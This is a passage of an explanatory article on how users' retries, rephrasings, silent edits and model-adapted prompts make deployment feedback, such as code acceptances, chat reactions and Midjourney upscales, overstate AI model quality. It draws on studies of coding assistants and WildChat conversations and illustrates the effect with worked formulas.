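# How user compensation for model flaws contaminates feedback used to train and evaluate models

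## How a user's repair becomes credit for the model

User compensation is anything people do to get a good result from an AI system despite its flaws, such as rewording a request, trying again, learning which phrasings work, or correcting the output themselves. Many companies train and evaluate their models on deployment feedback, which is any signal about output quality that comes from real use of a released system rather than from paid annotators. If that feedback records only the final result, the model gets credit for the user's work. A masked failure is a flawed output that the feedback records as a success.

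Suppose a programmer who writes billing software asks a coding assistant for a function that returns the date one month after an invoice. The assistant proposes eight lines, and she presses Tab to accept them. She then notices that the code adds one to the month without changing the day, so an invoice dated 31 January falls due on 31 February. She fixes it by adding two lines by hand. The log records only "accepted", just as it would if the code had been right from the start.

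Some real logs are about this simple. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training a code-completion model on live use, describes a small change to the open-source coding tool Continue. The modified tool reports accepted=True when the user presses Tab, and accepted=False if ten seconds pass without a Tab or the user makes some other edit. Training uses that value directly as the reward. The programmer adds the two extra lines after the keypress, too late to change the reward. In its documentation for Copilot, its coding assistant, GitHub similarly says that a high acceptance rate for inline suggestions indicates that they are "relevant and useful", though it also advises customers to look at several measures together.

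### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback, meaning a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a survey answer, is scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users ever press a feedback button. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of what developers type to a coding assistant, found explicit feedback on 0.6% of interactions and attributed this to developers having no reason to interrupt their work. Ratings also don't always concern the model's output. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues, 2024) studied 10,696 users of a Red Hat and IBM tool that writes code for managing computer systems. Of these users, 605 left a rating with a comment. Two thirds of the negative comments came from people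 who could not get the tool to run, and about 16% complained of poor suggestions.

Implicit feedback is a judgement inferred from users' behaviour, such as accepting an edit, rephrasing a request or leaving. It takes no extra effort from users and is plentiful. The completion model in the code editor Cursor handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*. But it is hard to decide what an act means. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), on rewards for coding agents, counts restating a requirement in other words as a rejection of the previous answer, and uses a language model to label conversations this way. *Reading Between the Lines* points out that acceptance, the usual measure for code completion, does not carry over to chat because people in a conversation often have nothing to accept.

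### From a log entry to a reward signal

A reward signal is the number that training tries to increase. The simplest way to get one from deployment feedback is to assign a value to each outcome. Jackson and colleagues illustrate this with 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 when the editor shows nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25, so showing it is better than showing nothing when users will accept it more than a quarter of the time. A policy gradient algorithm then has the model try varied suggestions and makes those that received a high reward more likely in future. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also accounts for the size of the suggestion, but p is still the probability that the user presses Tab. In the illustration, the faulty date function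 receives 0.75, the same reward that a correct one would receive.

User feedback can also reach the model less directly, through preference pairs, in which two answers to the same request carry a label saying which one the user preferred. Developers can train a second model, the reward model, to predict these labels, and then use reinforcement learning to train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the main model directly on the pairs. Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and gaze of crowd workers who read two answers side by side, and used these data to train a reward model that predicted the preferred answer 64% of the time, compared with 55% for a reward model that had only the text. They then ran DPO on the predicted preferences. Explicit feedback can also serve as a reward signal. In April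 2025, OpenAI added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to an update of the model behind ChatGPT. An error in the label passes through all of these procedures unless other evidence, such as results from a test suite, contradicts it.

### What users do about a flaw, and what reaches the log

Forms of compensation differ a good deal in how much evidence they leave behind.

| What the user does | Trace in a typical log | How the trace can mislead |
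|---|---|---|
| Retries the same request | Identical prompts, close together | The last attempt counts as a success in its own right |
| Rephrases the request | Similar prompts, close together | The second prompt can pass for a new task |
| Tells the model what to correct | A further message in the conversation | The session still ends well |
| Writes requests to suit a particular model (prompt adaptation) | None, because the work precedes the request | The model appears to handle ordinary requests better than it does |
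| Edits the output outside the conversation (silent correction) | None, unless the log follows the text after acceptance | The accepted output counts as correct |

Retries are the easiest repairs to find. *Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) examined a month of logs from Transform Code, a feature of Google's internal code editor that rewrites a selected passage on request. Of roughly 100,000 requests, about 7% repeated the previous prompt word for word, within ten minutes and in nearly the same place. In rare cases, a developer sent an identical prompt up to 13 times. If the thirteenth attempt works and the developer accepts it, a log that counts only acceptances records one success and omits the twelve earlier attempts.

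Google's editor records actions as small as a press of the Enter key alongside calls to the model, so the same logs show what developers did next in that stretch of code after acceptance. They deleted something in 32.9% of cases, typed in 28.7%, and sent a new request in 11.9%. Nam and colleagues caution that a new request may be a second try at the same job or the start of the next one.

A developer who wants to catch silent corrections therefore has to keep watching the text. *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (2022), an early attempt, checked whether code from GitHub Copilot was still in place, unchanged or mostly unchanged, at intervals from 30 seconds to ten minutes after acceptance. Sahoo and colleagues went further and defined a "strong acceptance rate" for Ansible Lightspeed, which counts a suggestion only if the user does not delete it, edits less than half of it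 and leaves its critical part, the name of the module that performs the task, unchanged. Returning users accepted 65.9% of suggestions in the ordinary sense and 49.1% in the strong sense. Most of the difference came from users deleting suggestions outright, which they did with 18% of those they had accepted.

GitHub has changed its own measure for similar reasons. *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, but that focusing heavily on this number could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that users accept and then retain. For coding agents, which carry out longer tasks and change many files, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) linked open-source developers' session logs to the code they finally committed. This showed what happened to the agents' code,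 which the conversations alone would have revealed little about. Of all the code the agents produced, 59.4% survived into a commit, and people deleted nearly 30% before that point.

Developers can also train the model on the repair itself. Echo, a code-completion method built by engineers at Tencent Cloud, compares the model's suggestion with the code that eventually remains at that place in the file, and uses the final code as the training target. Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Echo* that this raised the acceptance rate from 25.7% to 35.7%. With a method like this, the programmer's two extra lines would teach the model how to handle the end of a month, and the faulty version would count as a failed attempt.

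Recording every edit also introduces error. People routinely change good code, so a later edit on its own is weak evidence of a flaw. Among 1,710 accepted suggestions in which Ansible users altered the module name, Sahoo and colleagues found 346 where the user had only shortened a correct name to a form they preferred. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, collected 53,600 edits to code that developers had accepted from an assistant. Only 14% of the edit snapshots improved the quality of the code, for instance by fixing a syntax error or adding a comment. Another 10% customised it, and 56% changed what it did. That last group must include repairs of misunderstood requests, but it must also include many edits by programmers who were simply continuing their work. As a baseline, *Will It Survive?* (2026) found that across 215 open-source repositories,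 lines by AI agents that had been merged into the main code were not modified sooner than lines by humans.

### Repaired failures and unnoticed failures

The programmer in the invoice example might instead accept the function, glance at it, see nothing wrong and move on. The log again records "accepted", but at the end of January a customer gets an error message, and somebody else spends an afternoon looking for the cause.

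Both versions are masked failures, but they differ in who bears the consequences and whether logging can reveal them. In a repaired failure, the user noticed the flaw and fixed it or worked around it, so the final product is sound but the user lost time. In an unnoticed failure, the product is defective and any harm falls on whoever depends on it. Better logging can uncover a repaired failure because the fix or workaround leaves traces in principle, but an unnoticed failure involves no act to record. Retention measures even count an unnoticed failure in the model's favor. A faulty function that nobody touches has a retention rate of 100%, while the one that the careful programmer fixed may lose some of its credit. Echo has the same problem, since code that stays in the file with its bug intact becomes the target for the next model.

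Aggregate figures make it hard to tell whether an agent's code survived because it was good or because users checked it less. Baumann and colleagues found that more of the agent's code survived in sessions where the agent wrote practically everything (65.0%) than in sessions where human and agent shared the writing (55.9%). They don't treat this as a sign of quality, because it may equally reflect less scrutiny. Static analysis found that the sessions where the agent wrote practically everything introduced roughly 3.2 times more security vulnerabilities per committed line than the shared ones, which suggests less scrutiny, or at least not better code. The comparison is inconclusive, however, because the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

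### The arithmetic of apparent success

Three probabilities are enough to show how far a recorded success rate can drift from the quality of the model. Let q be the first-attempt success rate, the share of requests for which the model's first output is good. Let d be the chance that the user notices a flaw when there is one, and r the chance that the user repairs a flaw after noticing it. Suppose that the log counts an output as a failure only if the user notices a flaw and does not repair it. This happens with probability (1 − q) · d · (1 − r), and the apparent success rate, the share of requests that the recorded signal counts as successful, is everything else:

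S = 1 − (1 − q) · d · (1 − r)

S is never lower than q. The gap between them is the share of masked failures, which is the sum of (1 − q) · d · r for repaired failures and (1 − q) · (1 − d) for unnoticed ones.

How much does S respond when the model improves? With d and r constant, the derivative is

dS/dq = d(1 − r)

which is usually a small number. If users notice half of all flaws and repair 80% of those they notice, it equals 0.1. Raising q from 0.6 to 0.7, a large improvement that removes a quarter of all flawed outputs, then moves S from 0.96 to 0.97. Somebody who compares the two models in a live test has a much harder job as a result. At the conventional 5% significance level and 80% power, telling 0.6 from 0.7 takes about 350 requests per model, and telling 0.96 from 0.97 takes about 5,300.

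The quantity d(1 − r) also determines how strongly training favors good outputs over flawed ones. A good output is always recorded as a success, while a flawed one is recorded as a success with probability 1 − d(1 − r), which is 0.9 in the example. If each recorded success is worth one point of reward, a good output receives a tenth of a point more on average than a flawed one.

S can also change while the model stays the same. Suppose q stays at 0.6 and users, with more practice, repair 90% of the flaws they notice, up from 80%. S rises from 0.96 to 0.98, twice the gain that came from the better model. S also reaches 0.98 if users become less attentive and d falls from 0.5 to 0.25, with q at 0.6 and r at 0.8. A dashboard would show the same curve whether the model improved, users got better at repairing flaws, or users noticed fewer of them.

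So long as d and r are the same for two models, the better model still comes out ahead, by however small a margin. The order can reverse when they differ. Consider three models. Model A has the best first-attempt success rate (q = 0.7, d = 0.9, r = 0.5). Model B is weaker, and its flaws mostly go unnoticed (q = 0.6, d = 0.3, r = 0.5), perhaps because it writes fluently about matters its users cannot check. Model C is as weak as B, but its users notice most flaws and repair nearly all of those they notice (q = 0.6, d = 0.9, r = 0.9), as experts might with a tool that makes editing easy. Out of 1,000 requests to each:

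| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First output good | 700 | 600 | 600 |
| Flawed, and the user repairs it | 135 | 60 | 324 |
| Flawed, and the user does not notice | 30 | 280 | 40 |
| Flawed, noticed and left unrepaired | 135 | 60 | 36 |
| Apparent success rate S | 0.865 | 0.94 | 0.964 |
| Success rate if repairs counted as failures | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

Ranking the models by apparent success puts the best one, A, last. The final row shows the result if every silent correction were logged and counted against the model. Model C then drops from first place to last. It does belong below A, but model B now leads because nobody caught 280 of its flawed outputs. Correcting B's rank as well requires someone to check a sample of outputs independently of the user.

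The formula assumes that users never reject or complain about a good output, but the Ansible users, who preferred short names, did. It leaves out flaws discovered weeks later, and it counts a repair as a full success however long it took. A log that flags repeated prompts would record some repairs as failures, so its S would lie between the last two rows of the table.

The assumption most likely to mislead is that d and r stay constant while q changes. In the earlier example, q is 0.6, d is 0.5 and r is 0.8, so 40 of every 100 outputs have flaws, and users notice the flaws in 20 of them. If a new version corrects ten outputs with flaws users would have noticed, q rises to 0.7 and S to 0.98. If it instead corrects ten outputs with flaws nobody would have noticed, q still rises to 0.7 but S stays at 0.96, because fixing hidden flaws doesn't increase apparent success.

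The value of d doesn't depend on the model alone either. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two leading answers to questions on which the model had low confidence. When the model was wrong, 61% of them still adopted its suggestion. By contrast, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that people who reviewed applications for default judgments with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes. The same model could have a very different S in two such settings.

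### When users choose how hard to work

In the formula for S, repair either happens or does not. In practice people decide how much trouble to take, and they take less when the model needs less help. A small economic model by Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, captures this. It describes a user who writes and refines prompts. The capability of the AI model is θ, the user's skill at prompting is s (both between 0 and 1), and x is the effort the user spends. The quality of the final output is

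Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

which rises with effort, at a diminishing rate, towards a ceiling of 1. Each unit of effort costs k, and the user picks the x that makes Q − kx as large as possible. At that point one more unit of effort adds exactly as much quality as it costs, so θs · e^(−θsx) = k. Solving for x, and putting the result back into Q, gives

x* = ln(θs/k) / (θs) and Q* = 1 − k/(θs)

for the user's best effort and the quality that results. The solution requires θs to be greater than k; otherwise effort is not worth its cost.

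In this example, the user is fully skilled (s = 1), the cost is k = 0.05, and the model's capability rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

| | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Effort the user chooses | 4.6 | 3.5 |
| Quality at that effort | 0.90 | 0.9375 |
| Quality at a fixed effort of 2 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

An observer who looks only at finished work sees quality rise by less than 4 percentage points, but with effort fixed at 2, the same upgrade raises it by almost 17. The user is well aware of the difference because the net benefit, quality minus the burden of effort, rises by about 0.094. Roughly 60% of that gain is saved effort, which a record of outcomes doesn't show. The masking is more complete when effort is less burdensome. With k at 0.005 instead of 0.05, the two models yield quality of 0.99 and 0.994, and nearly all of the difference between them is in how hard people work.

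Whether a better model always reduces effort is less obvious, because capability pulls in two directions. It makes each unit of effort more productive, which is a reason to spend more, and it brings quality closer to the ceiling, which is a reason to stop sooner. Differentiating x* settles the question within the model:

dx*/dθ = (1 − ln(θs/k)) / (θ²s)

The sign depends on the numerator, which is negative when ln(θs/k) > 1, or θs > e · k. With k = 0.05, the threshold is about 0.14. Below this threshold, the AI model is so weak that improving it starts to make prompting worth the trouble, so effort rises. Above it, effort falls as the model improves, and both capabilities in the table are far above it. Jahani and colleagues assume that k is close to zero, so effort normally falls in their equations, although they write only that optimal effort "may change".

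Real users do not necessarily behave this way. In the experiment that accompanies the equations, people with the stronger of two image generators wrote longer prompts, although prompt length is only a rough measure of effort. The equations assume that users know how capable the system is and can work out how much effort is best. Real users find out by trying, and may discover that a better system makes use of detail that the old one ignored. The equations also imply that enough effort will get any quality out of any model, so they do not cover tasks that a weak model cannot do at all. Finally, they assume that users always know how good the output is, so they leave out failures that users don't notice. A user who overrates a flawed answer stops working on it too early, and the finished work is worse than the user believes.

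## How often users notice, repair or miss a flawed answer

The chance that a user notices a flaw (d) and the chance that they then repair it (r) are hard to measure in ordinary chatbot use, because a researcher would have to know which answers were flawed and what the user thought of them. The best substitute is the user's next message, which is available in two large public collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models, collected from a website where people try out and compare chatbots. WildChat contains over a million conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for letting researchers publish the logs.

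### What users write after a poor answer

*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) sorts users' reactions into five types, four of them negative. One author read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M with more than one exchange, excluded any that were offensive or not in English, and counted the reactions in the remaining 223.

| Type | What the user does | Example | Cases |
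|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase | Repeats or rewords the request | The same question in other words | 37 |
| Point out, with correction | Says that the answer is wrong and how to fix it | "No, I wanted..." | 18 |
| Point out, without correction | Says only that the answer is wrong | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Ask for clarification | Asks for something the answer should have contained | "Can you provide a code solution for this?" | 24 |
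| Praise | Thanks the model or confirms the answer | "Great!" | 9 |

About a third of the conversations (77) contained at least one reaction. Rephrasing was the most common, and it is easy to overlook because the user asks again without mentioning the failed answer. Praise is rare, but this doesn't show that users are unhappy, since they have less to gain from thanking a model than from correcting it, which can get them a better answer. Categorizing the reactions also takes judgement. A second reader reviewed 68 of the conversations, and the two readers' agreement on which messages were feedback was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

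Don-Yehiya and colleagues had no independent record of which answers were wrong, so they left out an earlier scheme's category for users who ignore an error and carry on. An older collection has such a record. In a sample of 100 conversations with an open-domain chatbot from 2019, annotators marked 48 errors but found only 11 reactions to them, so roughly three quarters passed without comment. This ratio may not carry over to users who need a working answer, because open-ended chat gives people less reason to correct a mistake than a task does.

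Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely, even for conversations from the same dataset, WildChat. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. In the 34 conversations from WildChat, 30 of the users' second messages contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth onwards. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 10,000 follow-up messages from WildChat, and it labelled 82% neutral, 17% negative and 1% positive.

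Much of the gap comes from what the researchers count. Liu and colleagues count a request to label the y-axis of a plot as negative feedback, since it implies that the plot was inadequate. Peng and colleagues count a message only if it openly expresses a judgement, such as by pointing out an error. In a sample they checked by hand, however, only 14% of the neutral messages were follow-up questions about the previous answer. Adding those would bring the share of reactions to about 30%, still far below the figure from the small sample of 34 conversations.

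Not every reaction points to a flaw. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then mentions that it should be vegan is adding a preference, although the message looks like a correction. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) asked a model which pieces of negative feedback would apply to everybody who asked the same question, and it judged that 47.9% would. A human who reviewed 165 of these judgments found 86% of them correct. If that holds generally, a count of rephrasings and corrections overstates the number of flawed answers by about a factor of two, leaving aside flaws that drew no reaction.

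### Failures that draw no reaction

Finding the flaws that users let pass requires a judge other than the user. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used language models to judge the answers in a random sample of 100,000 English WildChat conversations. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and the answers came mainly from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The sample excludes requests that the model refused immediately and conversations that WildChat had tagged as adversarial, explicit or unclassifiable.

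In the first stage of annotation, three newer models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) each tagged the conversations turn by turn from a fixed list of 50 tags for the chatbot's behaviour and 13 for the user's, such as "factual error", "intent missed" and "user corrects AI". In the second stage, Claude Opus 4.6 received only a short report of these tags and where the three models agreed, and decided from it whether the conversation contained a failure and of what kind. A failure is "visible" if the user noticed it and reacted by correcting the model, showing frustration or restating the request. It is "invisible" if the user did not notice it or did not react. A "mixed" conversation contains both kinds of failure.

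Opus found some failure in 62,557 conversations, or 63%. Of these, 12% were visible, 79% invisible and 9% mixed. Three patterns dominate the invisible ones, and each is more frequent than all the visible failures together:

- In a *walkaway*, the most frequent pattern, the conversation stops with the user's problem unsolved and without a complaint.
- In a *silent mismatch*, the model answers a different question from the one the user meant, plausibly enough that the user doesn't object.
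- In a *confidence trap*, the model states something false with complete assurance and the user accepts it.

Less often, a conversation drifts from its goal, repeats itself without making progress, recovers only partly from an error, or contains contradictions that the model never acknowledges. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can run the code and see that it doesn't work.

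Potts and Sudhof classify failures as visible or invisible by whether the user reacted in the conversation. Whether a failure was repaired or unnoticed depends instead on whether the user saw the flaw and what happened to it afterwards. A user may therefore have noticed an invisible failure, and a visible failure may still be masked.

| What happened | Potts and Sudhof's label | Kind of masked failure |
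|---|---|---|
| The user did not see the flaw | Invisible | Unnoticed |
| The user saw it and fixed the text in another program | Invisible | Repaired, by silent correction |
| The user saw it and gave up without a word | Invisible | Neither, because the flaw was noticed and left unrepaired |
| The user saw it, rephrased the request and got a good answer | Visible | Repaired |
| The user complained and never got a good answer | Visible | Neither, because the flaw was noticed and left unrepaired |

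The 79% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many flaws users overlook. It also depends heavily on conversation length. In 63% of the sample, the user sent one message and left after the answer, so they could hardly react visibly. Among conversations with several turns, the invisible share falls to 50%. The 79% and 50% figures together imply that at least 58% of all failures occurred in conversations with a single exchange. The multi-turn figure is the better guide to what users notice. If the annotations are right, users reacted to at least one flaw in about half of the multi-turn conversations that had any, and some users in the other half must have noticed a flaw and said nothing.

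The walkaway is the least reliable category. A user who got what they needed and closed the window leaves the same trace as one who gave up, so the label depends entirely on the annotator's opinion of the last answer. When Opus and GPT-5.4 read the conversations directly, they agreed on this label only 49% of the time, with a kappa of 0.16, which is barely better than chance. Agreement rose to 91% when both worked from the same tag reports, but that shows only that they interpret the tags alike, not that the tags are correct. For the tags themselves, kappa was 0.70 for "user corrects AI" but 0.49 for "factual error", so the models agreed more about what users did than about whether the answers were wrong.

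Model annotators can also miss flaws that users catch. In their 2026 experiments, Don-Yehiya and colleagues gave a judge model pairs of revised answers in which only one revision had fixed the problem a real user had raised. The judge preferred the fixed answer in 34% of cases when a large model had written the revisions, and in 54% when a small one had. These percentages are unreliable because another model decided which revisions counted as fixed, and on real conversations it agreed poorly with a human (kappa 0.24). On errors the researchers had planted, where agreement was good (0.81), the judge still chose correctly in only 55% and 81% of cases. A model annotator that reads a whole conversation can see the user's complaint, so the flaws it misses are probably those that nobody complained about. The estimated share of invisible flaws could therefore be too low as well as too high.

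Potts and Sudhof work for Bigspin AI, a company in this field, and recommend their categories to firms that monitor AI products. They therefore have a commercial interest in the finding that ordinary complaints miss most failures. They have published their code and data, so others can check it.

Since the chatbots in WildChat are long out of date, Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models, two from OpenAI (GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1) and two from Anthropic (Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6), answer the requests from 2,000 of the single-exchange conversations. The failure rate dropped from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10%. This is good evidence of progress, though Opus was grading its own answers and those of models about as capable. The great majority of the remaining failures were again invisible, but this was nearly automatic because no user ever saw the new answers. The test therefore doesn't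 show whether people today notice a larger or smaller share of the flaws that remain. The percentages for the full sample also imply a failure rate of at least 57% for single exchanges, well above 41.7%, which is a reason not to rely on the overall figure of 63%.

### Skilled and novice users

Users differ greatly in how they respond to a flaw. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof applied the same failure labels to 26,958 English conversations from a larger edition of WildChat, about 1,000 for each month from May 2023 to July 2025. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the user's skill in working with the AI, or "fluency", as minimal, low, moderate or high. The rating draws on 17 behaviours that raise it, such as refining a request over several turns, and seven that lower it, such as accepting answers passively. Their main results cover 20,969 of the conversations and exclude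 two large, unusual groups, one built around a viral recipe for writing image prompts and the other apparently from a bot in a gaming group.

| | Minimal fluency | High fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Mean task complexity (1 to 5) | 1.5 | 3.1 |
| Conversations with a failure | 24% | 64% |
| Visible share of failures | 12% | 59% |
| Invisible share of failures | 86% | 22% |
| Visible failures per 1,000 conversations | 29 | 378 |
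| Invisible failures per 1,000 conversations | 205 | 141 |

The last two rows are calculated from the percentages above them. Fluent users run into more failures, at least partly because they attempt harder tasks, but they react to most of those failures. A company would get about 13 times as many complaints and corrections from a thousand high-fluency conversations as from a thousand minimal-fluency ones, even though the minimal-fluency conversations contain more failures that nobody mentions. Highly fluent users are a small minority in WildChat, so they may not supply most of the complaints, but their share of the complaints is far larger than their share of the conversations.

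This difference in how often users react to flaws skews what developers learn about their model. Suppose developers count a conversation as a success unless the user reacts to a flaw. The apparent success rate would be 97% for minimal-fluency conversations, of which annotators judged 76% successful, and 50% for high-fluency conversations, of which they judged 36% successful. Developers would see many failures on ambitious tasks and almost none on beginners' simple questions, even though about a fifth of beginners' conversations contain a failure the user never mentions. Any training on user corrections would be skewed the same way, whatever its effect on the model.

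Part of the contrast comes from the method, however. The fluency rating and the failure label are drawn from the same conversation, and passive acceptance was the strongest single sign of low fluency. A user may therefore be rated less fluent because they let an error pass, or more fluent because they objected to it. Fluency is also rated per conversation, so the same person could count as fluent in one and as a novice in another. Potts and Sudhof fitted regressions that control for task complexity, the number of turns and the subject area, and fluency still predicted both more success and more visible failures. But such controls can't remove the overlap between the definitions of fluency and visible failure.

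A measure of experience that doesn't depend on the conversation would avoid the overlap. Anthropic (2026) used sign-up date in a report on learning curves among users of its chatbot Claude. Those who had joined at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude itself. The gap was about 3 points within the same kind of task, and 4 after further controls for the model, the country and the type of use. The experienced users also iterated more and handed over whole tasks less often. This supports the idea that skill matters, though the effect is modest compared with the contrasts in WildChat, and people who got poor results may have left before six months. If experienced users succeed more because they have learnt to work around the model's weaknesses, their higher success rate partly reflects compensation.

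### Rating buttons and repairs outside the chat

Ratings capture even less of users' experience than written reactions do. *Reading Between the Lines* covers about 6,300 conversations with Google's coding assistant, and developers clicked a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in only 2% of them. The tone of their messages provided far more feedback, with about 7% of turns negative and 1% positive. On Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI that finds papers and writes literature summaries, users rated fewer than 2% of the results. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) instead measures success by clicks on links to papers, partly because clicks predicted better than ratings whether a user would come back.

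A low response rate is a bigger problem if the people who respond aren't typical. According to *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which analysed rated conversations with Claude, users who give ratings are self-selected and may be more likely to do so after an especially good or bad experience. Ratings may therefore underrepresent mediocre answers that users fixed themselves. Companies could ask for ratings more often, but Chang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that frequent requests can make users less satisfied.

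Even users who rate honestly can only rate what they perceive. *Reading Between the Lines* points out that people may be frustrated by a correct answer they do not understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

Silent corrections are harder to track in a chat window than in a code editor. An editor can follow accepted text for minutes or months, but a chat window can't record what users change after they copy an answer into a letter or a spreadsheet. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) acknowledges this limit. It builds on a list of 24 behaviours that mark skilled use of AI, only 11 of which Anthropic could observe in conversations. In 85.7% of 9,830 multi-turn conversations from January 2026, users built on earlier answers to refine their work. That figure includes ordinary collaboration as well as repair, and it omits anything users did to the text afterwards.

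The omission makes one result hard to interpret. In about an eighth of the conversations, Claude produced an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users gave more detailed instructions in these conversations, but they were 5.2 percentage points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question the model's reasoning. Anthropic suggests that a polished product may make people too trusting, that accuracy may matter less in such tasks, or that users may check the work elsewhere, by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. The chat logs would look the same whether users missed more failures because they trusted a polished product or silently corrected more of them after checking elsewhere.

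## Prompts that users have adapted to a model's weaknesses

Users can also compensate for a flaw before the model produces anything. Someone who finds that an image generator ignores "a few birds" but handles "three birds" will write "three birds" from then on. The pictures then come out well on the first attempt, so these are real successes. But a developer who treats the logged requests as a sample of how people naturally ask will be wrong, because users have stopped writing the requests that fail.

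Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of requests in ordinary wording and on 85% of requests in wording experienced users have learnt. If 70% of logged requests use the learnt wording, the logged first-attempt success rate is 77.5%, while newcomers, who use ordinary wording, succeed 60% of the time. An update that raised the newcomers' rate to 70% and left the 85% rate unchanged would add only 3 points to the logged rate.

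Most of the evidence comes from image generators, where wording matters a great deal and many prompts are public. In *Optimizing Prompts for Text-to-Image Generation*, Hao, Chi and colleagues (2022) noted that the prompts that work best are often specific to one model and differ from what users would write unaided. To address this, they trained a language model to translate ordinary requests into wording the image generator handles well.

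### Midjourney prompts and "upscale" clicks

*Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023), a study by the team that later classified chatbot users' reactions, raises the concern that such prompts could contaminate training data. It examines Midjourney, an image generator that people then used through public channels on the chat platform Discord. A user types a prompt, receives four small images, and can click "upscale" to get a larger version of one. The researchers took an upscale as a sign of satisfaction, but noted that people sometimes upscale an image because it is comically bad.

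They collected 693,528 prompts from one channel in early 2023. They removed prompts that were not in English, contained pictures, or lacked text or a resulting image, which left 169,620. They grouped these by how many words each prompt shared with the one before it, which produced 107,051 threads, each meant to hold one user's attempts at a single picture. Users upscaled an image from a quarter of the prompts, and those prompts differed on average from the rest.

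| | Upscaled | Not upscaled |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 16.7 | 14.8 |
| Words per sentence | 14.2 | 12.6 |
| Share of "magic words" | 10.9% | 9.6% |
| Share of repeated words | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Perplexity | 2,173 | 2,855 |

Magic words are terms such as "8K", "cinematic" and "highly detailed", which describe nothing in the scene but which people add hoping for a better picture. Upscaled prompts had lower perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model (here GPT-2), so they were more predictable.

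The differences are small, but with so many prompts they are very unlikely to be due to chance. To test whether wording alone helps predict satisfaction, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from the prompt whether the user had upscaled an image. It was right 58.2% of the time on data where random guessing would score 50%. A classifier given only the images reached 55.6%. Neither is accurate enough for practical use, and the researchers stress that their features explain little of the variation between prompts.

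Prompts also changed within threads. In the 645 threads with at least ten prompts, later prompts were longer and more predictable than earlier ones, and they repeated more words. Users may realise that they left out a detail, or they may pick up phrases that the model responds to, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues find some support for both explanations. Only picking up phrases compensates for a weakness of the model, because a human illustrator would also need to be told about a missing detail, such as a laptop that the user wants in the picture.

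Longer prompts and more complex sentences suggest added detail, while magic words, repetition and low perplexity suggest adaptation to the model. The evidence for adaptation has several gaps. Longer texts tend to have lower perplexity anyway, as the researchers point out. They compiled the list of magic words automatically from words at least 100 times as common in the prompts as in Google's book data. The list includes "dinosaur", "logo" and "tattoo", which describe content. When the researchers repeated the thread analysis on prompts for another generator, Stable Diffusion, every trend held except the one for magic words.

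Automatic captions of the images support the view that users adapted their prompts to the model. Captions of upscaled images contained slightly fewer magic words and repetitions than captions of other images, whereas the prompts for upscaled images contained more. The extra magic words in those prompts therefore don't seem to reflect a difference in what the images show.

The researchers also found that prompts tended to get longer in threads that opened with a short prompt and shorter in threads that opened with a long one. They suggest that users converge on a length that suits the model. But they sorted the threads by whether the last prompt was longer than the first, so regression to the mean could produce at least part of this pattern without any adaptation.

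### What training on liked images would teach

Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe how a developer could turn these logs into preference pairs by taking one upscaled and one non-upscaled image from each thread and attaching the prompt that led to the upscale. Suppose a user types "a dog on a beach" and gets four dull images. She then tries "a dog on a beach, cinematic lighting, 8K, highly detailed" and upscales one of the results. The training pair consists of her second prompt, the upscaled image as the winner and one of the dull images as the loser.

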